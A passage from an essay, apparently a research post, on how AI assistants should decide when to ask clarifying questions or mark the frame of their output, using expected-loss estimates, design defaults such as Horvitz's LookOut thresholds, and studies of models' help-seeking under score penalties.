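This relies on somebody noticing an unwanted opinion in the morning and easily getting the job redone. Nobody will notice it if a program sends the texts straight to customers. In that case, the company should set the frame in its instructions and have the assistant record it with each text.

### When somebody else reads the text

A question lowers the employee's payoff by 0.5 but doesn't help the manager who later reads his memo, and the manager can't correct the assistant either. The assistant therefore has a reason to mark text that may reach other readers, even when it is sure what the user wants.

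Misunderstandings get worse when a message passes through a longer chain of readers. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a head of state who tells an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry without saying whether he wants preparation or action. The assistant chooses the more serious reading. The ministry's assistant takes the letter for an order when it could have been a query, and the minister takes the lack of hedging in the summary as a sign of urgency. Each step involves an ordinary misunderstanding, and nobody along the way has occasion to ask what was meant. Abbaschian also cites research by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to start clearing up a misunderstanding when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent. Anyone who passes on an ambiguous text should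 therefore not count on readers to ask what it means.

### Can an assistant know these numbers?

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the inputs. An assistant doesn't know what share of users want its view, how many of them notice a marker, or how much trouble a misreading will cause this one, so a calculation to two decimal places gives a false impression of precision.

Current models also respond badly to stated penalties for seeking help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) let seven models consult an expert and told them the expected score for doing so. When consulting began to carry a score penalty, all seven did it *more* often, by 0.7 to 12 percentage points. Some kept consulting even when it was certain to lower their score. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) raised the stated penalty for a question from 1 to 10, and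 none of its models adjusted sensibly. One asked every time, whatever the penalty. Another asked in 11% to 89% of cases depending on how the researchers worded the prompt, but the size of the penalty had no effect.

These results count much more against an assistant that calculates whether to ask for each new request than against a *default*, which designers choose in advance for typical cases. A designer can look at thousands of requests, find out what the users wanted, and set a rule that does well on average without knowing what the next user wants.

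*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's e-mail and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the chance that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing if the chance was below one threshold, filled in the calendar if it was above a second, higher threshold, and asked the user if it was in between. The thresholds could be calculated from how good or bad each outcome would be, or designers or users could set them directly. An assistant could likewise have a setting for people who always want to be asked, or never do.

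The stakes of a question are easier to rank than to measure. *UtilityBench* (2026) estimated the relative harm of errors on 15,000 questions by showing language models four questions at a time and having them pick the ones where a wrong response would do the most and the least harm. Users might rank the questions differently, but the models' ranking would be good enough to put a question about back pain above one about labour policy. Some developers already use cruder rules. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the agent should clear up any ambiguity before it does something irreversible, but needn't before a simple lookup.

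A rule for frames can be about as crude, because rough estimates are enough. With *p* at 0.2, the marked performance has the lowest expected loss for any *M* from 1.8 to 11, so the designer has to decide only whether an unnoticed mistake is about as bad as a noticed one, several times as bad, or far worse. A somewhat wrong estimate also adds little loss. If she chooses the marker and *M* turns out to be 1, the expected loss per request is 0.10 higher than necessary. If *M* is really 20, it is 0.18 higher, compared with 2.36 higher for the unmarked performance.

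The best default may not be the one most users would pick. Four in five users in the example would prefer an unmarked performance, yet performing is the wrong rule once *M* exceeds 1.8. In contract law, default rules fill the gaps that the parties leave, and Ayres recalls that he and Rob Gertner gave several reasons why the best rule can differ from the one most parties would have agreed on. One is that a party has a reason to speak up when the default suits them badly. Under the own-view policy, the student sees at once that she must ask for a speech, but under the performance policy, the firm's owner can't tell that she has been badly served, so she has no reason to speak up.

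A model may not follow the rule even when it is written down. The robot model that asked every time also didn't follow an explicit rule about when to ask. A developer may have to train the rule into the model or apply it in separate software, and then test how often real users mistake a brief for advice.
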